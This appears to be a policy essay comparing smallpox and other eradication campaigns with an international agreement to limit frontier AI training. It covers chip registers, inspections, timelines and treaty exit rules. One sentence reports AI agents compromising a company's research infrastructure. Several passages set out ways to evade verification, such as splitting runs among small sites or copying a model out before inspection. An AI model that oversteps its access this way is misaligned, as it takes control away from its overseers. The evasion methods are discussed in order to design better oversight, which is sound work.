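Organisations rarely collapse because a member withdraws. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) applied survival models to 532 organisations from 1909 onwards and found that an average withdrawal did not raise the risk of an organisation ending, but the departure of a founding member did. Organisations that lost an economically powerful member were more likely to survive, perhaps because the remaining members carried out reforms or the departing member returned. The United States was both a founder of WHO and its largest donor,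 so these last two findings give opposite predictions for WHO. The findings also don't cover the quality of the work that continues after a withdrawal.

A recent test came in January 2026, when President Trump signed a memorandum ordering American agencies to stop participating in and funding 66 international bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) lists 31 UN bodies and 35 others. Trump had ordered the withdrawal from WHO separately, a year earlier.

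The list is less sweeping than it looks. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas point out that it includes only a handful of the roughly 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization. Most of the other non-UN entries are forums, coalitions or funds. The United States isn't a member of some of the UN bodies listed, including the UN University, which published von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's analysis and so had an interest in the matter. The government kept its seats in the UN and the World Bank, where it has a great deal of influence.

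Even so, four or five formal withdrawals by one country would equal or exceed a normal year's total for the whole world. The episode supports Mattes's finding that a leader with different supporters changes policy more, but it gives less reason to rely on democratic restraint, because the president could order the withdrawals by memorandum. It also fits a pattern in which governments leave bodies where they have little influence. The same administration stayed in the network of AI institutes after members changed its name and emphasis.

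An international organization can survive losing American money. The UN Population Fund survived cuts in US funding under Reagan, George W. Bush and Trump, according to Duck of Minerva's *How international organizations can resist political shocks* (2022). Other countries may still follow the United States out, but it would take time to see whether they do. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more countries left over the next five years.

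## Which features carry over to AI safety, and which do not

An international AI body could copy much of the organisation of the smallpox and Guinea worm campaigns. It could not count on similar results, because the companies and governments it would have to restrain want the AI systems they are building and may be able to hide them.

Several research groups have worked out how such a body might operate. One of the most detailed plans is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025). They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI that is much smarter than people. Their draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training AI models above a fixed amount of computation. They accept that governments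 don't yet have the political will to sign it, but the treaty is specific enough to compare with an eradication campaign.

### How AI differs from a disease

Almost nobody gained from smallpox. The Soviet weapons programme was an exception, but even the Soviet Union wanted the disease eradicated. Advanced AI brings companies revenue and may bring states military power, so a country that holds back gives up some of those gains. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An outside payment could persuade a poor country to finish eradicating a disease, but no plausible payment would persuade the United States or China to give up a lead in AI.

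How much this matters depends on what leaders believe. If they think a new model will enrich their own country while its risks fall on everyone, they face the prisoner's dilemma that Barrett described for the last country in an eradication campaign. If they think nobody could control the model, they will expect it to harm their own country too, and each government will mainly need assurance that the others have stopped. Barnett (2026) adds in *The Closing Window* that governments and companies may find it especially hard to resist models that can automate AI research, because their danger is less obvious than that of models that can directly cause harm.

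An eradication campaign ends when cases reach zero, but AI safety has no agreed end point. It also has no proven tool, as the British institute's directors warned in November. A limit on computing power only gives researchers time to look for one, so it is more like the screwworm barrier in Panama, which keeps the pest from spreading north, than like vaccination.

Rivals can also change their behaviour on purpose. Mosquitoes became resistant to DDT without intending to, whereas a company or government could read an agreement and divide its work among sites too small for inspectors to notice. A secret training run produces heat, an electricity bill and a computer file, rather than the visible patients of a hidden smallpox outbreak.

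An AI safety programme would have fewer places to watch than the smallpox campaign did, which makes monitoring easier. To check Ethiopia for smallpox, workers visited more than 20,000 farmers' associations. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processor chips, three companies make the fast memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced designs. China is building its own supply chain, which would add a few more places to watch.

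There are not many large data centres either. A 2023 estimate found between 335 and 1,325 worldwide that draw more than 10 megawatts, although it probably missed some. Nuclear inspectors already work on that scale. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out about 3,000 checks a year at more than 1,300 nuclear facilities, according to the Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a research centre at Uppsala University.

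### Copying the campaigns' methods

An organisation outside any one government could keep a register of chips, train inspectors and maintain a library of tests, so that this knowledge would outlast a government in London or Washington. The host could be a new body or an existing one. The Institute for Law & AI's *International AI Institutions* reviews 49 proposals for new AI bodies, but notes that governments often prefer to extend an existing organisation.

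An international body could not do all the verification itself. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that the IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies, and that letting an international body spy would expose states to new risks. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would therefore run their own checks and see everything the joint technical body received, much as the United States and the Soviet Union both had laboratories testing smallpox specimens. A private host like the Carter Center could help develop verification methods, but governments would be unlikely to let a charity into their military data centres.

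Contact between technical staff during disputes is probably the easiest feature to copy. Baker and colleagues favour a standing commission of experts, which arms control agreements have used to settle ambiguities and minor violations. Its members should know one another before a crisis. The US–China channel for AI incidents, by contrast, had no publicly known staff in mid-November. Unlike smallpox vaccinators, AI experts know secrets worth stealing, so it would be safest for them to work together on shared methods, such as how to count chips or seal a sensor.

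Rewards for reporting would need more changes. Anyone could recognise a smallpox rash, and a false alarm took little effort to check. Perhaps only a few hundred people would know about a secret training run, and each could lose their career or go to prison for revealing it. They would need protection as well as money. The MIRI draft would cancel confidentiality agreements that stop people from reporting violations, and offer asylum to informants and their families. It also allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each country, so false reports could waste them. A large reward could tempt informants to exaggerate, as some smallpox searchers in the Ogaden probably did.

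An independent critic of an AI safety programme would be harder to set up than polio's monitoring board. That board can judge the polio programme from case counts and vaccination data, but an AI critic would have to see unreleased models and inspection reports, which companies and governments want to keep private. The Institute for Law & AI describes a similar worry about proposed scientific panels on AI, since researchers studying digital technologies often can't get the data they need, whereas climate scientists have plenty. Fixed terms and a separate budget would help protect the critic, but it would also need a legal right to see the evidence. It should be free to publish its conclusions even when the evidence has to stay secret.

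Starting where success is likely would mean starting with large data centres. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could check AI development there within a few years if they made a serious effort. It predicts that detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons would face severe political obstacles. But starting in some countries before others can backfire, because strict rules in one country may drive chips and researchers into another. Smallpox eradication did not have this problem, since vaccinating people in India did not drive the virus into Ethiopia. Countries that start early would therefore need export controls on chips from the beginning.

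Negotiators should be most careful about copying deferral. Without a clear end point, a decision can stay open for decades, like the one on destroying the smallpox virus. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the limits they propose once researchers have a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment (making AI act as people intend) and agree that their methods are effective. They leave the exact conditions open. Even precise conditions may not hold, as the polio vaccine switch showed.

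Barnett sorts setbacks by how easily governments could reverse them, which is a useful way to choose what to defer. A state that refuses inspections can accept them later, but a dangerous model or a more efficient training method is almost impossible to undo once it exists. Chips that governments have lost track of are difficult, though not impossible, to find again. Negotiators could therefore postpone inspections of military sites until inspectors had worked in civilian data centres for, say, two years without a leak. They should also set a date to revisit the question in case that condition is never met. Postponing the chip register would be a mistake, because chips become harder to trace as they spread.

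### How outsiders could check an agreement

| Method | What exists | What someone must build | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Sales data and a few large manufacturers | A shared register covering each chip from factory to scrap | Smuggled chips and secret stockpiles |
| Data centre inspection | Satellite images; nuclear inspectors' cameras and seals | Access rules and a trained inspectorate | Small or disguised sites |
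| Monitoring of training runs | Power meters and early prototypes | Tamper-proof sensors and computers that both sides trust | Runs split among undeclared sites |
| Evaluations | Tests of models that companies choose to share | Proof that the tested model is the one in use | Undeclared models and abilities that the tests don't reveal |
| Whistleblower protection | Reporting schemes in other fields | Asylum rules and regular private contact with inspectors | Small, loyal teams |

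Chip records are a good place to start. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but has identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent. They think a fuller search would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking the chips themselves, because rogue data centres are hard to detect. A register would show who was supposed to have each chip, but inspectors would still have to find out what the owner was doing with it.

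Satellites can help find large data centres. In one test, a program that analysed satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten also think that a determined government might hide a site with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. They rely on a single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better.

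Inspectors could monitor training inside a known data centre by requiring the operator to declare every job its chips had run, then checking the declaration. Sensors would measure power use or the data passing between chips, and inspectors would look for activity that the declared jobs didn't explain. They could also rerun randomly chosen pieces of a job on their own computers and see whether the results matched.

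In a large company, small measurement errors could hide an entire training run. If the measurements were accurate to within 5 per cent, a company with 500,000 chips could hide about 9 million chip-days of work a year. Training a model on 20,000 chips for just under four months takes about 2.3 million chip-days.

Security features inside the chips could provide more exact information, but Baker and colleagues doubt that the current ones are strong enough. They cite Intel's count of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's hardware security technologies. They estimate that replacing 4 million AI chips with safer ones would cost around $120 billion. External sensors would be easier to add to existing chips, though inspectors might need millions of them. Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade both kinds of monitoring until engineers make substantial progress.

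Evaluations measure what a model can do, regardless of how much computation went into it, which is closer to what governments care about. However, Barnett notes that standard tests often miss important abilities, and that it is hard to convert a score into a level of risk. A laboratory could determine whether a scab contained smallpox virus, but a low score on a safety test can mean either that a model is harmless or that the testers asked the wrong questions.

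Governments could protect whistleblowers without waiting for new technology. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, not counting staff at Microsoft. If each member of a group that size had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would report it would be 94 per cent. For a team of 30, it would be 26 per cent. The true odds would probably be lower, since a government would pick loyal people and watch them. Secret teams could also shrink as AI takes over more of the work.

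### Why better algorithms weaken a fixed limit

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval for those above 10²². The ban would have covered DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. But researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so each year a developer needs less computation to produce a model with the same abilities.

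Suppose a dangerous model takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. If each chip performs 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, 20,000 chips can train it in 10 million seconds, or just under four months. A limit of 10²⁴ operations leaves a hundredfold margin. If the computation needed falls by a factor of *g* every year, the model will take 10²⁶ ÷ *g*ᵗ operations after *t* years. The limit will no longer prevent its training once *g*ᵗ reaches 100, after log 100 ÷ log *g* years.

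| Yearly gain in efficiency | Limit fails after | Chips needed after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 6,700 | 2,200 | 740 |
| 10 times | 2 years | 2,000 | 200 | 20 |
| 50 times | 1.2 years | 400 | 8 | fewer than 1 |

These chip counts assume that the developer still completes the run in just under four months. Even if efficiency only triples each year, within eight months the run would need fewer than 10,000 chips, and satellites may then fail to find the site. Outsiders could therefore lose the ability to detect a violation years before the limit itself became useless.

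Estimates of the yearly gain vary widely. Scher and colleagues use a factor of three. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of ten, with an 80 per cent chance that the figure is between two and 50. The MIRI Technical Governance Team's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gets 60 by giving some ability levels more weight than others, while the median in the same analysis is 16. MIRI wants governments to act quickly, so high estimates suit its argument, but they also mean that its proposed limit would fail sooner.

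A ban on large training runs might slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains it measures to changes that save more computation as models get larger. If so, developers limited to small models would benefit much less. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that researchers need computing power to test new ideas.

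Both points are reasonable, but relying on them would be risky. Epoch AI notes the first study extrapolated from experiments about 100,000 times smaller than the runs it drew conclusions about, and thinks better training data may explain much of the progress. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which sometimes cuts the computation needed by a factor of 30 or more. A ban on new large runs would not stop them from doing this with existing large models.

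Governments could respond by lowering the limit every year, but then inspectors would have to watch many more places. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts, enough power for about 100 H100 chips. Monitoring AI would then lose much of its advantage over searching for smallpox village by village.

They could also restrict research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for officials to interview many of them and track where they work. The International Science and Technology Center, founded in 1994 to keep former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs, is a milder precedent. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) goes further and suggests monitoring financial records for chip rentals and running sting operations against people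 willing to join a secret project.

These methods might expose a large programme, but they could easily miss three people with a new idea, and they would put many innocent scientists under surveillance. Monitoring researchers would also achieve less if AI did the research. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up progress towards superintelligence very much. That now looks out of date, because Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports signs by mid-2026 that AI was helping people do more work on OpenAI's own software.

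Epoch AI's best guess is that even a limit with a hundredfold margin would last only two years, much less time than malaria planners expected DDT to last.

### A suspected secret training run

Suppose the United States and China have joined an agreement like the MIRI draft. An informant tells American officials that a Chinese data centre is secretly training a banned model, though its operators have declared that it runs weather forecasts. The same problems would arise if China suspected an American site.

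Baker and colleagues describe responses that become more severe if the doubts remain:

1. **Ask for an explanation.** A standing commission of experts asks China to account for the discrepancy.
2. **Investigate the site.** Inspectors interview more staff, check more chips and compare power records with the declared work.
3. **Look at the code.** Chinese employees examine it first, and foreign inspectors may follow if that doesn't settle the matter.
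4. **Pause the work.** China switches off some or all of its AI chips while the investigation continues.
5. **Apply a partial penalty.** Other members impose a limited cost even though the evidence is still uncertain, so that repeated ambiguous violations don't go unpunished.

A health worker who suspected smallpox could send a specimen from the patient to a laboratory, and the result revealed no military or commercial secrets. Staff could isolate the patient and vaccinate the neighbours before the result arrived, and they did little harm if the illness turned out to be chickenpox. The closest AI equivalent to this containment is switching off a large data centre, which could cost its owner a great deal of money if the report were false. Governments would therefore hesitate to do it.

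Gaining access could be the biggest difficulty. The MIRI draft requires the host country to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after an Executive Council has approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. A better rule would let any one member demand an inspection unless a large majority objected. Baker and colleagues suggest other states could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation. But a government might refuse for innocent reasons, such as protecting military work in the same building.

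Even 24 hours is long enough to copy a model out of a data centre. The draft allows officials to search people and vehicles leaving the site, but files can also be sent out by cable. The largest openly available models take up about one terabyte, which can be copied in under 15 minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits a second. Somalia kept smallpox searchers waiting for about six months after September 1976, and there were still patients to find when the search began. But in six months, the training run in the earlier example could finish and its owners could erase the records.

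Governments would also have less reason to report a violation than they had to report an outbreak. When Somalia finally cooperated, it received money, vehicles and staff to end its epidemic, but a government that admitted a secret training run could expect sanctions. Lighter penalties for early admissions might help, provided they were still heavy enough to deter cheating.

If inspectors did find a banned model, China could agree to delete it, but Barnett points out that nobody knows how to prove that every copy is gone. Training normally leaves many copies on different chips, and someone may have taken another before the inspectors arrived. Six weeks without a new case could show that a village was free of smallpox, but no waiting period would show that a copied model had disappeared. Other governments would therefore have to keep watching for its use as long as it remained dangerous.

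## How the design changes with short and long timelines

Governments would need years to train inspectors, trace chips and agree on rules for entering data centres, and they may not have that long. Most of the evidence published in 2026 points towards a short timeline, although parts of it are weak.

### Signs of faster progress

The most detailed evidence comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do. Between August and October 2026, a small METR team spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes how the team examined internal performance data, computing and staffing figures and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster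 growth in computing power did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how one analyses the tests, and drops to 1.4 if models from other companies are included. A forecaster who had expected AI to need six more years at the old pace before it could do most AI research would now expect it to need about five and a half years at 1.1 times that pace, or just over two at 2.9 times.

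Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. The smallpox commissions could choose which villages to visit and publish what they saw, whereas METR's readers have to trust its summary. One reason to take the result seriously is that METR's own staff had not expected much acceleration, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI.)

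Evidence from publicly available models supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong signs of acceleration in three of four measures by April. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

Forecasts still vary by several years. In 2025 Scher and colleagues cited independent experts whose median dates for automating AI research ranged from 2028 to 2033. Mowshowitz quotes a more recent extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, in which AI plausibly does nearly all of Anthropic's research by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks superintelligence is only a few years away, according to Rodriguez and Cox.

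OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an "automated AI researcher", which Fortune (2026) describes as a system that could set its own research questions. A company's target is weaker evidence than a forecast, because ambitious goals attract investors and staff. But OpenAI says it met its previous goal on time, which was to build an AI "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

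### Signs of slower progress

METR looked mainly at tasks with clear answers, and AI may help less with other kinds of research. OpenAI reports that, over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and that AI agents did very little high-level planning. It expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to become bottlenecks, and thinks a shortage of computing power may become one too.

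Bottlenecks can greatly limit how much AI speeds up research. If AI did four-fifths of the work ten times faster and the rest took as long as before, research as a whole would go about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did that four-fifths instantly, research would go only five times faster.

METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but a year is a short horizon. Governments should probably treat a timeline of under five years as more likely, though a study of one company over a few months can't rule out a much longer timeline.

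### How long campaigns took to start

| Programme | Decision | Start of the main work | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinderpest, Joint Programme 15 | 1961 | 1962, in four countries | 1 year |
| Malaria eradication in Sri Lanka | 1955 | 1958 | 3 years |
| Smallpox, worldwide | 1959 | 1967, with the intensified programme | 8 years |
| Smallpox in Ethiopia | 1959 | 1971 | 12 years |

OpenAI's target is 15 months away. The rinderpest programme was the only one of these to start within that time. It began with four neighbouring countries, an effective vaccine and existing veterinary services. Smallpox campaigners also had a good vaccine in 1959, so their delay came mostly from a lack of money and political interest. Governments that cared enough could therefore move much faster than WHO did on smallpox.

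The AI institutes have been fairly quick by these standards, since their network agreed joint testing guidance less than three years after the Bletchley summit. But an agreement to limit AI would be much harder to negotiate than guidance on measuring it.

### A simple model of governments leaving

Suppose a programme needs every one of *k* governments to take part. Each government changes λ times a year on average, and each change ends that government's participation with probability *d*. Each government then leaves at a rate of λ*d* a year, and the chance that none has left after *T* years is exp(−*k*λ*dT*).

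In an invented example, three governments each change once every five years and have a one in ten chance of leaving the programme at each change. Then *k* = 3, λ = 0.2 and *d* = 0.1, so the combined exit rate is 0.06 a year.

Governments that leave sometimes return. If absent governments come back at a rate of *r* = 0.2 a year, an absence lasts five years on average. The chance that any one government is taking part then settles at *r* ÷ (λ*d* + *r*), or about 91 per cent.

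| Years since the start | Chance that no government has ever left | Chance that all three are taking part at that moment |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 84% | 87% |
| 10 | 55% | 78% |
| 20 | 30% | 75% |

A vaccination campaign can recover after a government temporarily drops out. On these numbers, each government would take part for about 93 per cent of the 20 years, and health workers could vaccinate the children they had missed after it returned. Absences still do harm. Nigeria's boycott, for example, let polio spread to about 20 countries.

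A limit on AI may not recover from a single lapse if that is enough for someone to train a dangerous model and copy it. The training run in the earlier example took just under four months. If absences last five years on average, about 94 per cent of them would last longer than four months. The chance of going 20 years without an absence that long is about 33 per cent, only slightly higher than the 30 per cent chance of having no absences at all. For such a limit, preventing a departing government from training a model straight away is more useful than hoping that it rejoins.

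The results depend heavily on *d*, which nobody knows. If one change of government in 50 led to an exit, the chance of 20 years without an exit would be 79 per cent. If three in ten did, the chance would be 3 per cent.

The model also assumes that governments leave independently, but an American exit could easily prompt a Chinese one. It leaves out leaders who change their minds while in office, governments that cheat without leaving, and countries that never joined. It treats the United States, which holds a presidential election every four years, the same as China, where Xi Jinping has led since 2012. It also doesn't cover the possibility that the limit itself fails as algorithms improve, which could happen before any government leaves.

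### Designs for short and long timelines

| | Under about five years | Over about fifteen years |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Existing AI institutes and diplomatic channels | A permanent organisation with its own staff |
| Members | The United States, China and a few chip-making countries | Most countries with large numbers of AI chips |
| Legal form | Agreements between leaders | A treaty that legislatures approve |
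| Main work | Sharing warnings and preparing to stop dangerous work | Inspecting sites and updating limits |
| Money | Whichever governments can pay at once | Several funders, none of them indispensable |
| Likeliest failure | It starts too late or does too little | It loses members, money or its purpose |

A small group is quicker to assemble and has fewer governments that might leave. In the illustration, increasing the number of indispensable governments from three to ten would reduce the chance of ten years without an exit from 55 to 14 per cent. A long-term organisation needs more members, because other countries could eventually build advanced AI themselves. It should therefore be able to keep working when most members are absent.

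On a short timeline, governments also need emergency measures agreed and practised beforehand. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes developing and testing emergency response plans. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a conditional treaty, under which AI development would pause if AI safety institutes judged its risks unacceptable. Such a treaty may be easier to sign than an immediate halt, since governments that doubt the danger can expect the pause never to happen.

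The institutes might not recognise the danger in time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, nearly four months later, even though it had unusually good access to the company. A government institute that depends on voluntary access could take longer. A conditional treaty would therefore need to give the institutes a legal right to data from training runs in progress, and set the trigger low enough to allow for delay.

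Another difficulty is that when a company restricts work on one model in an emergency, its researchers can move that work to other models. After OpenAI's agents compromised research infrastructure in July 2026, the company paused one form of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on its new Astra model because the model might have dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, Astra's share of the computing power in the training that OpenAI analysed fell by 59 per cent, but researchers moved work to other models, which made up for about 85 per cent of the reduction.

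That may have been safe because OpenAI's concern was specific to Astra, but it would not be if the danger came from a training method that other models also used. An emergency agreement should therefore specify both what companies must stop and what they may do with the chips this frees up.

### Useful steps and conflicts between them

Some steps are worth taking on any timeline. A chip register would make an emergency pause easier to check and could later support a treaty. The US–China incident channel would be useful in either case if both governments named its staff and agreed what to report. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by declaring some of their AI hardware and funding research into verification. The United States and China could then exchange confidential lists of data centres and warn each other before major training runs. Tests of inspection methods would follow,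 and then a formal agreement.

The plan has no dates. On a short timeline, governments could not complete one stage before starting the next, and they might have to test inspections while still negotiating what the inspections were for.

Short and long timelines conflict more directly on other steps. With a long timeline, negotiators would want inspectors to work in civilian data centres for a couple of years before trusting them with anything more sensitive, but on a short one they might have to accept checks they knew were imperfect. A long-lasting treaty should probably go through legislatures, which makes it harder for a new leader to abandon, but this takes time. A quick agreement between leaders could also reduce the pressure for a stronger one.

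Scher and colleagues give a technical reason not to wait. Their draft mainly restricts the training of new models. If a model that can automate much of AI research already exists, governments will also have to control how people run it, which needs more intrusive checks. METR's findings suggest that this is already becoming a problem. Delay can also make the task harder in other ways, much as HIV would have made smallpox eradication slower and more dangerous had the campaign come later.

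The malaria planners had a good reason to hurry, but in doing so they neglected research and had little to offer when spraying failed. An emergency agreement on AI should set aside money and staff from the start for slower work, such as developing better inspection tools and building a permanent organisation. Governments will need both if the timeline turns out to be long, and will have lost little by paying for them if it turns out to be short.

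### Two plans for halts lasting decades

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the first phase, countries would immediately adopt laws and create institutions to stop anyone from developing AI that people cannot control. International institutions would then prevent rivalry between states from undoing the restrictions. In the last phase, scientists would work out how to build powerful AI that stays under human control.

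Under this plan, national regulators could stop training runs, withdraw licences and, in extreme cases, dissolve companies and auction their assets. *Local Detours on A Narrow Path*, a critique that focuses on China, doubts that such regulators could be independent in a one-party state. It also warns that local officials might protect AI companies that bring growth and prestige. During China's air pollution campaign of 2013–2017, local governments under-reported emissions and disabled monitors until the central government sent its own inspectors. Somalia's health officials also hid smallpox, so an AI agreement should not rely only on national reports. China's nuclear power industry is more encouraging, because its regulators are not independent either but do work with international inspectors.

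MIRI's draft agreement is more specific about how a halt would last:

- **Duration:** the agreement has no end date, and the restrictions stay until members agree to lift them.
- **Revision:** members hold a review conference every three years. The Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can amend the text by consensus. A technical body can change detailed definitions sooner unless the council objects.
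- **Exit:** a country must give 12 months' notice. In that time it has to hand over its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, or disable them permanently.
- **Enforcement:** members start with measures such as sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort they may use sabotage or military strikes against a project, even in a country that has left.

Three years between conferences is too long if algorithms improve quickly. At Epoch AI's best guess of a tenfold gain each year, a limit with a hundredfold safety margin would fail after two years, a year before the first conference. The technical body's power to act sooner and the draft's ban on research into better training methods are therefore essential, although the ban is hard to enforce.

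The exit rule is meant to solve the problem in the survival model. If a country had to give up its chips before leaving, its departure would no longer count as a lapse. A notice period can also give a country time to reconsider, as the United States did after giving notice to WHO in 2020.

But a country that wanted to leave to build superintelligence would have a strong reason to keep its chips. In 12 months it could complete three training runs like the one in the earlier example. MIRI's *Summary* presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict, because it includes procedures for settling disputes and leaving in an orderly way. Those procedures might work well for most countries, but if the United States or China refused to hand over its chips, the other would have to choose between accepting the breach and attacking a nuclear power.

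Scher and colleagues describe some stronger options. Each country could install switches that let the other permanently disable its chips, or chips could stop working unless several countries kept renewing their licences. Important data centres could also be put in third countries. These measures would make leaving much harder, but each side would worry that the other might switch off its hospitals' or banks' AI systems during an unrelated crisis.

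### Would a long halt collapse?

The critique of *A Narrow Path* argues that states often stay in treaties only while it suits them. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons, and the United States abandoned a treaty on missile defence when its priorities changed. China may have more reason to leave an AI agreement once it can make enough advanced chips at home. In the survival model, even a fairly low risk of withdrawal at each change of government produces a 70 per cent chance that at least one of three states will leave within 20 years.

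Supporters can point out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty has lasted since 1970 and has 191 members. It may have limited the spread of nuclear weapons even though it did not stop every country from acquiring them. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. If leaders believe this, they will have much less reason to leave such a treaty.

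That reply depends on leaders believing it for decades. A successful halt might weaken the belief, because people would see no disaster, just as donors lost interest in yaws once it became rare. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is also an imperfect comparison, because it let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas an AI halt would require the countries furthest ahead to give up the most.

Even a temporary halt could help, though. Scher and colleagues accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but want governments to prepare for longer because nobody knows how hard alignment will be. If the agreement later collapsed, the danger would be lower if researchers had used the time to make progress on safety, but if countries had used it to stockpile chips, the collapse could set off a faster race than the one the agreement had stopped.

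Some people think a short pause would be enough, because AI could do much of the safety research itself. OpenAI gives that prospect as one reason for building an automated researcher, but also says that nobody can assume safety work will keep pace. Scher and colleagues doubt that early systems would be both capable enough to solve the hard problems and safe enough to trust. Both views are speculation about systems that do not exist yet, so governments should not base the length of a halt on either view.

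### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A long halt would give officials power over data centres and let them track researchers. Under MIRI's draft, it would also give the United States and China the most control over when the restrictions ended. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse these powers, but argue that the present course is worse. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed the company, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world.

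This is a serious reply, but it doesn't remove the objection. The surveillance would begin as soon as the agreement did, while the extreme concentration of power it is meant to prevent might never happen. Narrow legal powers, outside oversight and restrictions that expire unless members renew them would all make abuse less likely, but each renewal would give a reluctant government an easy chance to leave.

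The halt would also delay better medicines, cheaper goods and other benefits of more capable AI. MIRI's draft would let people keep using existing models and would allow specialised systems such as self-driving cars. But countries could still lose patients whom more advanced AI might have saved, and these losses would grow with every year of the halt.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo and his colleagues in July 2026, tries to keep more of the benefits. It aims to spread the development of superintelligence over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year, as one of its authors told Axios (*First look*, 2026). Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the United States and China would jointly control the supply of new chips, locate existing ones and move them all to data centres that both could audit, so the two countries would not need to trust each other.

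Life would still change fast under this plan. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) reports that the economy in the scenario roughly doubles every year and only 8 per cent of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. A government might find this easier to defend to voters than a 20-year halt, though mass unemployment could still bring that government down. The plan also requires officials to keep deciding how much progress is safe, under pressure from companies and rival states. The *AI 2040* web page carries a warning that limits on giant computer clusters would gain time but might not prevent extinction by themselves.
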